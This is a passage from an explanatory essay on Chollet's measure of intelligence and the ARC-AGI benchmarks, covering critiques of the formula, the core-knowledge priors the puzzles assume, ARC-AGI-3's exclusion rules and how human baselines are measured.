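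These rules are meant to hold P constant rather than calculate it. ARC's original score does not calculate E either. It records whether a solver got each puzzle right, and the test limits experience by giving everyone the same few demonstration pairs. Chollet thought it would be more direct to let solvers ask for new examples and to count how much feedback they needed. *ARC-AGI-3* is closer to this idea, because it scores a system's efficiency in unfamiliar games by comparing the number of actions it takes with the number people take. Its score does not include P, so a fair comparison with people still requires the system to have no more relevant knowledge than they do. The high scores of recent language models make it urgent to find out whether they meet that condition.

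### Can anyone calculate it?

No program can compute the algorithmic complexity of every string. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, adds that no program can even estimate it to within a fixed margin for every string. Gurevich, a logician, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of efficient learning. He finds Chollet's mathematics unconvincing and notes that Chollet proves no theorems with it.

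Gurevich also objects that the results depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes a string's complexity by no more than a constant, the length of a program that translates between them. Theorists usually ignore this constant, but it does not cancel out of a ratio. He imagines a task with 1 bit out of 100 missing, which gives a difficulty of 0.01. In a language that makes every program a million bits longer, the difficulty becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost 1.

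The same change would also alter the results of the worked example. The numerators of P and E are differences between complexities, so the extra million bits cancel there but remain in the denominators, and both values fall almost to zero. A's result rises from 1.2 to about 20,000 and B's from 0.22 to about 11,000, so A's lead falls from more than fivefold to less than twofold. The ranking can also change. A third system with a difficulty of 0.2, a P of 0.3 and an E of 0.1 would score 0.5 before the change, well below A, and about 25,000 after it, above A.

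Nobody would choose such a wasteful language, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle fix a language with very little built-in information. But someone would still have to choose it, and the formula doesn't specify how. Gurevich concludes that algorithmic complexity can serve Chollet as inspiration, which is how he thinks most researchers use it. Chollet's own position is close to this, since he says that he is not offering the one true definition of intelligence and that anyone using the formula as a target would need a computable approximation.

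Computable approximations of algorithmic complexity can help predict how hard people will find a problem. Hernández-Orallo's survey *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes the C-test, which asks for the next letter in sequences such as "a, d, g, j". Its designers calculated each sequence's difficulty with a computable variant of algorithmic complexity. In early experiments, people did worse on sequences with higher calculated difficulty, and their results correlated fairly well with their IQ scores. Chollet listed the lack of a numerical measure of generalization difficulty among ARC's weaknesses, and proposed a similar check of whether the puzzles people find hard also have a high estimated difficulty.

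When Gurevich consulted the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, Valiant asked what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. The same check would partly answer his question. A strong match with human performance would show that the formula captures something real about puzzles, though not that what it captures is intelligence.

### Where does knowledge end and learning begin?

A harder problem for Chollet's approach is separating meta-learning priors, which he wants to measure, from knowledge priors, which he wants to control for. He says the line between them is subjective because knowledge helps people learn. For example, he lists assumptions about continuity in space and time as a meta-learning prior, but the expectation that objects move along unbroken paths is a central part of core knowledge, which he treats as knowledge about the world.

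The choice affects the result. Suppose 10 of A's 20 starting bits are general assumptions about continuity. If the tester counts them as knowledge, A's result is 1.2, as before. If the tester counts them as part of A's intelligence and leaves them out, P falls to 0.1 and the result rises to 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, with everything else unchanged.

The formula does not distinguish between the two kinds of prior. Chollet defines P in terms of the whole starting system, including its learning procedure, so anything in that procedure that helps to specify the solution raises P, even if he would informally call it intelligence. This may matter little in practice, since a very general learning strategy contains little information about the solution to any particular puzzle. But for moderately general assumptions, such as continuity or the expectation of symmetry, the formula can conflict with the informal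 argument.

Giving every solver the same puzzles and assuming they share the same priors partly avoids the question of whether an assumption, such as continuity, counts as knowledge or as learning ability. The answer does not affect a comparison between two solvers who both make the assumption, but it matters when only one of them does.

### Measuring without a human yardstick

Other researchers reject the idea of building a measure around people. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or situation that a computer could simulate and that gives the agent rewards. Their formula is

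universal intelligence = sum over all environments of 2<sup>−K</sup> × V

where V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment and K is the environment's algorithmic complexity. Simple environments count for more: one that takes ten more bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight.

Legg and Hutter do not subtract prior knowledge. An agent gets full credit for a reward, however it acquired the ability to earn it. But knowledge of a single task adds little to the score, because the sum covers every computable environment. They reckon that Deep Blue, which can only play chess, would score lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. The breadth of their measure therefore partly limits the credit for prior knowledge, as P does in Chollet's. They also leave out computing resources, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not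 be more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. How fast an agent learns from data does count, since slow learners miss out on rewards. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain is specialized for the human senses.

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) tried to turn this kind of definition into a single practical test for any biological or artificial system, present or future, whatever its speed or ability. They argued that ordinary intelligence tests could not do this because they rely on the skills and knowledge of healthy adult humans, and because simple specialized programs can score well on them without being intelligent. *AI Evaluation* describes a program of under 1,000 lines, written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003, that averaged 96 on a dozen IQ tests,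 close to the human average. Sanghi and Dowe said plainly that it was not intelligent. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues later proposed a field called universal psychometrics to measure the abilities of animals, people, machines, hybrids and groups of any of these.

### The case for a human scale

Chollet replies that no intelligence is general in an absolute sense, and he compares it to physical fitness. If researchers tested people on running, swimming and throwing, the results would probably correlate, and the researchers could speak of general fitness. Yet the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialized in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map, which resembles navigation, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb when asked for the longest route. They can pack shapes together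 in two dimensions, but find it much harder in three and effectively impossible in four.

Chollet concludes that any measure of intelligence needs a defined range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range people can meaningfully assess at present. He writes that an "anthropocentric frame of reference" is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", but allows that very different intelligences could exist and have value.

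Chollet cites the No Free Lunch theorem to support his view that human intelligence is specialized, but the theorem does not refute Legg and Hutter, because it gives every possible problem equal weight, while they give simpler environments more. Leike and Hutter (2015) raise a more damaging objection in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, where they prove that Legg and Hutter's measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of the abstract computer that defines complexity. Legg and Hutter had already conceded that this choice could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the computer was simple. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points to another bias. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but those at or below 100 almost completely determine an agent's score.

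Universal tests have also been disappointing in practice. *AI Evaluation* reports on an early one that compared people with Q-learning, a basic trial-and-error learning algorithm. The results made sense for people and for Q-learning separately but did not show the actual difference between them. Hernández-Orallo suggests that the test was too simplified. He also admits that tests are harder to build when the tester can assume less about the subjects, and that intelligence tests for people work because they are so specialized for people.

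All this supports Chollet's claim that someone has to choose a point of view, but it does not show that the point of view must be human. A designer who wanted to compare dolphins with robots would have good reason to choose another. A human point of view is sensible for comparing machines with people, but it limits what the score means. A system that scores badly may be poor at learning what people learn easily but good at learning other things.

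More recent critics think this limit disqualifies the approach. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition centred on people cannot claim to be general, and cites Chollet's own statement that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Since he already accepts this, the objection is mainly to the word "general". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes the more serious point that "human level" has no clear meaning, because people differ so much in culture, education and access to tools. This is a problem for any test that has to decide how much skill or practice is typical of a person. It matters less for the choice of priors, as long as the test relies only on knowledge that all people have.

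## Which priors do reasoning tests assume?

Chollet's rules for a fair test require the designer to list every prior that the test assumes, and in 2019 he did this for ARC. The four headings in his list are objectness, goal-directedness, numbers and counting, and basic geometry and topology, which correspond to Spelke and Kinzler's four systems. Under each heading he names one or more abilities and illustrates many of them with puzzles. Some of the puzzles require much more than the infant ability of the same name.

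### Finding the objects

Chollet divides objectness into cohesion, persistence and influence through contact. Cohesion means separating a grid into objects, either by spatial contiguity or by colour. If a red bar lies flush against a green one, grouping by contiguity gives a single two-coloured object, while grouping by colour gives two bars. Both criteria give the same objects in other puzzles, such as one with separate stripes of different heights, where the solver has to recolour the tallest stripe blue and the shortest one red.

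Cohesion also includes dividing the grid into zones. In a puzzle that Joffe and Eliasmith describe in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, grey lines split the grid into black regions, each with one coloured cell at its centre. The solver fills each region with a colour that depends on its central cell, such as pink if the cell is blue or orange if it is red. The cells of a grey line touch and share a colour, as the cells of an object do, but here they mark boundaries between regions. The solver has to colour in the black cells, which serve as empty background in many other puzzles.

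### One grid, three answers

Even when a grid has only one colour on an empty background, there are several ways to group its cells into objects. In this grid, 2 is red and 0 is empty:

```
2 2 0 0 0
0 0 2 2 0
0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 2
```

If cells belong together only when they share an edge, the grid contains three objects: the pair in the top row, the pair in the second row and the single cell at the bottom right. If sharing a corner is enough, there are two objects, because the second cell of the top row shares a corner with the third cell of the second row, which joins the two pairs. If all cells of the same colour belong together, there is only one object.

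Now suppose the solver has to count the objects and draw a row with that many red cells. The correct answer could be three, two or one, and the demonstration pairs have to settle which. Some inputs are better at this than others:

| Input grid | Objects if cells must share an edge | Objects if a corner is enough | Objects if colour decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two red cells far apart | 2 | 2 | 1 |
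| Two red cells touching at a corner | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The grid above | 3 | 2 | 1 |

If the answer for two distant cells is two, the solver can rule out grouping by colour but can't choose between the other two rules. If the answer for two cells that touch at a corner is two, only the shared-edge rule fits. If it is one, both other rules fit, and the solver also needs an example with distant cells. A puzzle author who overlooks this can write three demonstration pairs that all look clear but leave the test input with more than one defensible answer.

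People who write programs for ARC constantly face this choice. The code library in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (2024) has settings for whether cells that touch only at a corner count as connected and whether an object may have several colours. *Large Language Model (LLM) as a System of Multiple Expert Agents* (2023) describes ten ways to divide a grid into objects, combining two treatments of colour with five options for further restrictions, such as keeping each object within one row or column. Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, show a grid in which two green objects become one if corners count.

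Other test designers specify in advance what counts as an object. *Compositional-ARC* (2025), a related test on 10 by 10 grids, defines an object as cells of one colour that touch at edges or corners. This avoids the ambiguity, but solvers no longer have to work out what the objects are, which is part of the challenge in ARC.

Core knowledge does not settle the question either, since young infants find objects mainly by their movement. The program by Joffe and Eliasmith starts with one definition of an object and tries others only if the first fails or makes the changes between input and output too complicated. They believe people do the same. If they are right, objectness is more a ranking of likely groupings than a rule, so two solvers could both have the prior and still find different puzzles easy.

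### Persistence and contact

Persistence means that an object still exists when noise obscures it or another object covers part of it. Chollet's example is a denoising puzzle, in which the solver has to tell the real shapes from stray cells. He adds that objects in the input often but not always reappear in the output, sometimes changed. A solver should therefore expect objects to persist unless the demonstration pairs show otherwise. Psychologists attribute a stronger assumption to infants, that a solid object cannot vanish.

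Chollet illustrates contact with the sliding-shape puzzle and another in which a diagonal line grows until it meets a red obstacle and then rebounds. In both puzzles, contact ends or redirects a movement. However, the sliding-shape puzzle breaks Spelke and Kinzler's contact principle, under which objects do not affect each other at a distance. The position of the blue shape determines which way the red one moves, although several empty cells lie between them. In *A Neurodiversity-Inspired Solver for the Abstraction & Reasoning Corpus (ARC)*, Ainooson, Sanyal and colleagues write that the red object in a puzzle of this kind "gets attracted to the blue block". Magnets behave this way, but solid objects normally do not.

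### Goals

Chollet's example of goal-directedness is a puzzle in which a line crosses the grid, turns at obstacles and reaches a goal efficiently. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) gives the example of drawing the shortest path through a maze. Chollet notes that the grids do not represent time, but that people can often treat the input and output as the start and end of an intentional process.

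Such puzzles support Chollet's view that this prior may not be necessary. A solver can follow the rule "go straight and turn at obstacles" without thinking of the line as wanting anything, and a program can find the shortest path through a maze by comparing lengths. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) includes agents and their goals among the knowledge ARC relies on, whereas *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) leaves them out. Chollet's list does contain the heading, so the disagreement may be about whether a test assumes a prior that can give solvers an advantage but isn't required.

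### Counting and comparing

In Chollet's main counting puzzle, the solver has to find the object that appears most often. Other puzzles involve sorting objects by size, repeating a pattern a fixed number of times, or adding and subtracting. All the quantities are smaller than about ten.

Adults can easily count to that limit, but core knowledge seems to represent only up to three things exactly and larger numbers roughly. If one object appears eight times and another four times, a rough sense of number is enough to choose between them. If they appear eight and seven times, the solver has to count them or pair them off to see which has one left over. Pairing off requires no number words, so someone who cannot count could still solve the puzzle. But it is a deliberate procedure, and experiments on infants do not show that people can carry it out from birth. Chollet includes addition and subtraction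 because they are part of Spelke's number system, but ARC requires exact results for these too.

### Geometry and topology

The last heading is the broadest. It includes lines and rectangles, symmetry, rotation, connecting points, telling the inside of a boundary from the outside, and moving, copying, resizing or stretching shapes. In one puzzle, the solver has to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another, draw the symmetrical version of a shape around a marker. Chollet also lists orthogonal projection, which on a grid can mean extending a straight line from a cell until it meets another object at a right angle.

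*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaling puzzle with a rectangular frame that has holes of various shapes. The solver has to crop the grid to the frame, resize the coloured objects and put each one into the hole of the same shape. This requires recognizing a shape at a different size, one of the abilities for which the evidence from early childhood is weak.

Containment looks simpler. In one of the puzzles that Ainooson and colleagues describe, the solver fills every closed hole with yellow. But whether a hole is closed depends on how cells connect, as in this small diamond, where 3 is green:

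```
0 3 0
3 0 3
0 3 0
```

Most people would probably describe the picture as one green ring around a closed hole. To get that result, a solver has to let corners connect the green cells but not the empty ones. If corners do not connect any cells, the empty middle cell is a closed hole, but the four green cells around it are separate objects. If corners connect all cells, the green cells form a single ring, but the hole is not closed because the middle cell connects diagonally to the empty cells at the corners of the grid.

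The four headings also overlap. Ainooson and colleagues wrote 76 operations for solving ARC puzzles and labelled a sample of them with the priors each one uses. Many operations in the sample have two labels.

### How the list has changed

Later versions of ARC have kept the claim to use only core knowledge, but the list of priors has changed:

| Prior | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
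| Objects | Cohesion, persistence, influence through contact | Persistence | Coherent, lasting things that can move, collide or hide one another |
| Agents | Goal-directedness, useful but perhaps not necessary | Goal-directedness | Agentness: some objects act with intent and pursue goals |
| Number | Counting, comparing, sorting, adding and subtracting, up to about ten | Elementary number sense, including counting | Not listed |
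| Geometry and topology | Lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, containment, projection and more | Connectivity, symmetry | Symmetry, rotation, inside and outside, connectedness, holes |
| Physics | No separate heading | Not listed | Gravity, momentum, bouncing |

The priors listed for ARC-AGI-2 are only examples, so the shorter list does not mean that its designers dropped any. The designers describe what is new in the puzzles as new ways of combining known rules, not as a new prior. Two of these innovations are symbols that the solver has to interpret and rules that depend on context.

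In a puzzle with a context-dependent rule, the solver picks out shapes and stacks them on the left or right of the grid, depending on a cue such as the colour of a shape's outline. The solver has to discover that the cue controls how the rule applies, but needs no further knowledge about the world to do so. Discovering this is the kind of inference the test is meant to measure.

Symbols are a harder case. ARC Prize's web page for the test, *ARC-AGI-2*, describes them as having meaning "beyond their visual patterns". In Chollet and colleagues' example, coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes serve as a key. The solver has to give each grey shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Favole and colleagues add that a grey shape without a match disappears.

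The puzzle defines what each rectangle means, so the solver does not need to have learned the sign beforehand, as they would with an arrow. But the solver does have to realize that one part of the grid shows how to treat another. Most adults know this device from the keys on maps and charts. None of the six core systems that Spelke now counts covers marks that stand for something else, so a key fits Chollet's original idea of innate priors poorly. It might fit the later standard of what children acquire before the age of four, but only if children that young can use one.

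ARC-AGI-3 lists physics under its own heading, although earlier puzzles already involved gravity. Chollet and colleagues give "objects fall down" as an example of a typical ARC-AGI-1 rule. Bouncing also appeared earlier, in the puzzle where a line rebounds from an obstacle. Neither gravity nor momentum is among Spelke and Kinzler's three principles for objects. Infants soon learn that things need support, so a basic understanding of falling is probably universal, but the infant experiments described earlier do not show that an understanding of momentum is.

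Agentness matters more in ARC-AGI-3 than goal-directedness did in 2019. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the grid changes in response to the player's actions, so the designers can include objects that pursue a goal over time. A player who fails to recognize such an object may be unable to predict what it will do next. This brings the test closer to Spelke's agent system than a pair of still grids could.

*ARC-AGI-3* gives no reason for leaving out counting. The change makes the list fit core knowledge better, but the games still involve quantities. The first level of one game gives the player three lives, few enough for infants to keep track of. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues still include "elementary integer arithmetic" among the priors for the grid puzzles.

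### Tests that do not list their priors

Chollet argues that if priors stay implicit, they may give an unfair advantage to people or to machines. Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s that inspired ARC, leaves its priors implicit. Each problem shows an array of figures with the last one missing, and the test-taker chooses the missing figure from several options. The test's designer published no list of its priors, but programs that solve the problems give some idea of what they are.

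Daniel Rasmussen and Chris Eliasmith wrote one such program around 2010. It represents each figure as a list of numbers, calculates how each figure differs from the next, averages these differences and applies the average to the last visible figure to predict the missing one. The method works only if the figures have a reading order and the same change runs through the whole sequence. Rasmussen and Eliasmith built both assumptions into the program, so it does not discover them itself. People also have to make similar assumptions, which may be easier for those used to reading tables.

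The answer options in a Raven-style problem can also show which features matter. If two options differ only in shading, the test-taker knows that shading matters. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that Raven-style problems look similar to ARC puzzles but do not require the solver to generate an answer. An ARC solver gets no options and has to work out which features matter from the demonstration pairs.

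It's also hard to write the missing list after the fact, because the priors a problem requires depend on how someone solves it. According to Ainooson and colleagues, many early studies assumed that people turn the figures into symbols or words and reason about those, especially on harder problems. Researchers later documented unusually strong results among autistic people and linked them to visual imagery, or manipulating the pictures in the mind. Programs based on this idea solved Raven's problems by transforming whole images, without first picking out the objects. So some solvers may not need objectness for a problem that seems to require it. The same could be true of ARC, and its published list is best read as describing how its designers expect people to solve the puzzles.

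The assumed priors are even less explicit in Bongard problems, which the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published in the 1960s. Each problem shows six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find what distinguishes the two groups. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* compares them to ARC puzzles because both require learning from a few examples. In one problem, the left side has triangles and the right side has quadrilaterals, so the solver has to ignore size, position and tilt. In another, the figures are large on the left and small on the right, so size is the answer. Bongard did not list which features a solver should consider. Solvers also normally state the answer in words, so the test involves language even when the drawings do not require it.

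ARC avoids the problem with language, and its list of priors at least lets critics check each one against the evidence. But a designer can turn a heading as broad as "basic geometry and topology" into more rules than anyone could write down. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* calls the core knowledge that ARC requires "enormously open-ended". Chollet himself wrote that it was unclear whether ARC captured people's innate priors correctly.

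### Conventions of the grid

Some critics think ARC also assumes priors that are not on its list. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, describe it as a small world of pixel grids with "its own idiosyncratic priors". They accept that ARC resembles Raven's test but warn that similar-looking tests can measure different things, for example if one depends more on splitting up a picture or on familiarity with the format. Researchers have shown that Raven's results are related to general intelligence, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou know of no such evidence for ARC.

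They do not list the peculiar priors they have in mind, but programs for solving ARC puzzles contain several candidates:

- One colour is the background and does not count as an object. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) takes the most common colour as the background and cites a convention in ARC that the background covers the largest area. The program by Ainooson and colleagues starts by assuming that it is colour 0, which ARC normally displays as black. Neither assumption is completely safe. *ARC-GEN* (2025) describes a puzzle with pink rectangles on a cyan background.
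- Straight lines across the grid may be dividers. Favole and colleagues have their program look for such lines and exclude them from the search for ordinary objects, since they could otherwise join up things that belong to separate zones.
- The border of the grid is solid. In Joffe and Eliasmith's program, the operation called "gravity" moves an object until it touches either another object or the border.
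- "Down" means towards the last row of the file, because that row appears at the bottom of the screen. A solver that receives only numbers has no other reason to think that things fall in that direction.

Some puzzles also resemble particular things in the real world. *ARCANA* (2026), which introduces another grid-based test, identifies two public ARC puzzles that people can naturally interpret as flowing water. Water fits the object system poorly because it doesn't hold together as a bounded whole. Such analogies seem to be rare, since the same search of the public puzzles found no others as explicit.

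These conventions affect the test's fairness in different ways. The first is close to ordinary perception, since people readily see a large, even area as a background, but a machine may lack it. A solver can often infer the others from the demonstration pairs, for example when every moving shape stops at the border. This takes some extra reasoning but no prior familiarity with ARC. A convention becomes a hidden prior when the demonstration pairs don't settle it and the solver has to guess what the author intended, as with corners in the counting puzzle.

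ARC-AGI-3 uses some video game conventions. Its designers try to avoid similarities with existing games, but they still use levels and, in at least one game, lives. Anyone who has played video games will recognize both. The first level of each game is deliberately easy so that newcomers can learn how it works without instructions.

The public training puzzles can teach these conventions too. ARC Prize says the 1,000 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 are designed to "expose and teach" the core knowledge priors, and it advises developers to train their systems on these puzzles. People should already have the priors, so Chollet did not expect practice on the training puzzles to improve their scores, but he said someone would have to test this. If practice helped people, that would suggest the puzzles require something beyond core knowledge, such as familiarity with the grid's conventions.

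## What knowledge should a test keep out, and do human test-takers lack it?

A list of permitted priors makes a comparison fair only if the designers also keep other useful knowledge out of the test. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, note that Chollet deliberately left language and other "learned symbols" out of ARC. They think this makes it harder for a language model to answer by recalling something similar from its training text. People can also answer from memory when a puzzle draws on what school or culture has taught them. Designers give the puzzles to members of the public to show that solving them takes no special training, but these people are adults who have had years to pick up knowledge beyond the core.

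### The exclusion rules of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has the most detailed rules about what to keep out. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, its games never contain numerals, letters, recognizable pictures of real things such as flowers or keys, or cultural conventions such as green for "go". An arrow would presumably break the same rule. A player who recognizes a picture of a key will look for a door, and so learns part of the goal without exploring the game. ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the games as built without the cultural knowledge that a model would usually rely on.

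The designers also withhold each game's informal title, which could give away the goal or the rules, and show the public only a four-character code such as ls20. The instructions tell an AI model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what winning involves.

Resemblance to known games is harder to rule out. In *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, a Push to Talk article about how the foundation made the games, the developer Lukas Donkers explains that a puzzle is easy for anyone who has seen it before. The designers therefore check whether a single program could solve two of their games and be at most half as long as two separate solution programs combined. If it could, the games are probably too similar.

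This check is fairly lenient. Suppose two games each need a 100-line program. They fail only if a joint program needs 100 lines or fewer. If the two programs shared 75 lines, the joint program would need about 125 lines and the games would pass. The check also compares the games only with one another, so it would not detect a resemblance to a commercial game.

The rules limit what designers put into a game, but they can't stop players from reading unintended meanings into it, such as green for "go". Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played. One player correctly guessed that a green endpoint was the goal and headed towards it before anything in the game had confirmed the guess. The player may not have relied on the colour, since the end of a path looks like a goal in any colour.

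### How much do familiar cues help?

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people rely on the kinds of cue that ARC-AGI-3 excludes. The researchers built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then changed what the player could see while keeping the layout, the rewards and the shortest solution the same. For each version, they recruited a different group of 120 people online, paid them for finishing and told them nothing about the goal.

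| Version of the game | Average time in minutes | Average deaths | Different game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for a danger and fire for a ladder | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Empty space filled with textures resembling platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
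| The same, but no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects, meanings, platforms and similarity all masked at once | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Replacing the game's pictures with plain blocks removes what Dubey and colleagues call semantics, the knowledge of what a pictured thing is and does. This knowledge is mostly acquired, and players needed more than twice as long without it. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 players did so when both were plain blocks. Players of the original game used the pictures to work out the goal.

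Dubey and colleagues also changed the game's physics in one version and its controls in another. When they turned the game by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, people took about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect. The version with all visual cues masked was so frustrating that many people gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many players said they could finish it only by memorizing it.

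The altered games might simply have been harder to look at, so Dubey and colleagues gave a smaller version to a program that learns by trial and error and starts with almost no knowledge of the world. The program did about equally well when they masked meanings, objects or platforms. It needed nearly twice as many steps when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. They attribute this to the program's type of neural network, which has an assumption of visual similarity built into its design.

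Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors matter more than specific ones. The most important in their ranking is the expectation that visibly distinct things are worth exploring, followed by the expectation that similar-looking things behave alike. They add that infants acquire these priors earlier than knowledge about particular kinds of object. The ranking is less secure than it looks in the table, because some versions mask two things at once. The decoy version also uses plain blocks, which already add 2.5 minutes to players' times, so the decoys themselves add only 3.4. Filling the empty space adds 2.9 minutes, and removing similarity adds another 2.9. Objects still rank first, but the four effects are similar in size. The decoys also did not remove objectness in Spelke's sense, since players could still see separate blocks but had too many of them to explore.

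Familiar cues can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did, because it found prizes hidden in the empty space.

### What does "100% solvable by humans" mean?

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two people solved each puzzle or game. This does not mean that any one person solved them all, and the average person's score is much lower than 100%. The studies behind the claim also differ in whom they tested and how.

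LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of people on ARC-AGI-1, *H-ARC*. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave most of them five randomly chosen puzzles each. About ten people tried each of the 800 public puzzles, with three attempts and no time limit per puzzle. Of the 946 people given the harder evaluation puzzles, 242 dropped out. LeGris and colleagues estimate that the true average for that group lies between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how the dropouts would have done.

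The ARC Prize Foundation ran its own human tests of ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues invited 407 people to 90-minute sessions, mostly in San Diego, and paid them $115 to $150 plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco on similar terms. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while the foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. About ten people tried each game. Each person had one attempt of up to 30 minutes and had to complete every level for the game to count as solved.

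| Test | Average success | Puzzles or games that someone solved |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public training puzzles | 76.2% within three attempts, 72.6% within two | 98.8%, by at least one person |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation puzzles | 64.2% within three attempts, 60.2% within two | 98.8%, by at least one person |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 66% of attempted test inputs, or 75% when grouped by puzzle | 100%, by at least two people |
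| ARC-AGI-3, 25 public games | 42% of plays (145 of 342) | 100%, by at least two people |

LeGris and colleagues call the middle column a measure of performance and the last column a measure of competence. Performance varies with pay, time pressure and recruitment. In their study, a third of the people given the evaluation puzzles solved every one they tried, and a sixth solved none. Two early testers of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The competence measure shows that people can solve a puzzle, which a designer needs to know before calling a machine's failure on it a shortcoming.

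The 100% figure is also a result of selection, because the foundation drops or revises any game that fewer than two people solve. If only one person in five can solve a game and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or about 62%. A game that most people can't solve therefore has a good chance of being included. On the public games, which the designers describe as easier than the private ones, success ranged from all ten players on one game to two of 14 on another.

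### The human baseline of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 scores a system on how many actions it takes, so it also needs a human standard of efficiency. For each level, the foundation divides the human number of actions by the system's and squares the result. It originally took the human number from the second-best player on that level, but found that luck affected this standard too much, because in one game an early blind choice could rule out the shortest solution. It now uses the median player among those who completed the level.

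Suppose five people complete a level in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 60 actions. The baseline was 24 under the old rule and is 30 under the new one. A system that takes 60 actions would have scored (24/60)<sup>2</sup>, or 16%, and now scores (30/60)<sup>2</sup>, or 25%. The foundation also raised the cap on each level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one weak level no longer rules out a perfect total. The foundation says the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point, for both people and AI.

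People who fail a level don't affect its baseline. A score of 100% therefore means doing as well as typical successful players on every level, which the average tester did not do. Most plays of the public games ended before the last level, and unfinished games lose many points. In a five-level game, someone who completes only the first three levels can score at most 40%.

Only a person's first run at a game counts, because after practice the game would test memory instead of learning. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that more than 1,200 people played an early release online and that persistent players eventually found the shortest possible solutions. The foundation did not use these results for the baseline because some players might have practised anonymously before logging in.

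### Do people solve the puzzles with core knowledge?

Scores show that people can solve the puzzles, but not what knowledge they use. People's descriptions of the puzzles provide some evidence of this. Ecanow, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Core knowledge objects in reasoning and language use*, analysed a study in which people solved ARC puzzles and wrote explanations for others, who had to solve them from the explanations alone. Both the writers and the readers relied on the core knowledge principles of cohesion and contact, which supports Chollet's choice of objectness as a prior. But adults writing for other adults will use words for things and what they do, so the explanations cannot show that the writers used no other knowledge.

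Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) compared how well people solve different kinds of puzzle in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*. They gave 75 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 40 people supervised by video call and to 220 people online. With three attempts, the supervised group solved 89.5% on average and the online group 80.1%, though individual scores online ranged from 13.7% to 100%. Ahn and colleagues sorted the puzzles into four categories similar to Chollet's. If people lacked one of the priors, the puzzles in that category should have been harder. In the supervised group, no category was significantly harder, but puzzles with more complex rules were. The goal-directedness category had only nine puzzles, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

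People also made the same mistakes. In one puzzle about completing a rotating pattern, 54 people in the online group found the right answer on their first attempt, but more people gave one of three common wrong answers. They seem to have shared assumptions that led them away from the intended rule. These assumptions could come from core knowledge or from a similar upbringing.

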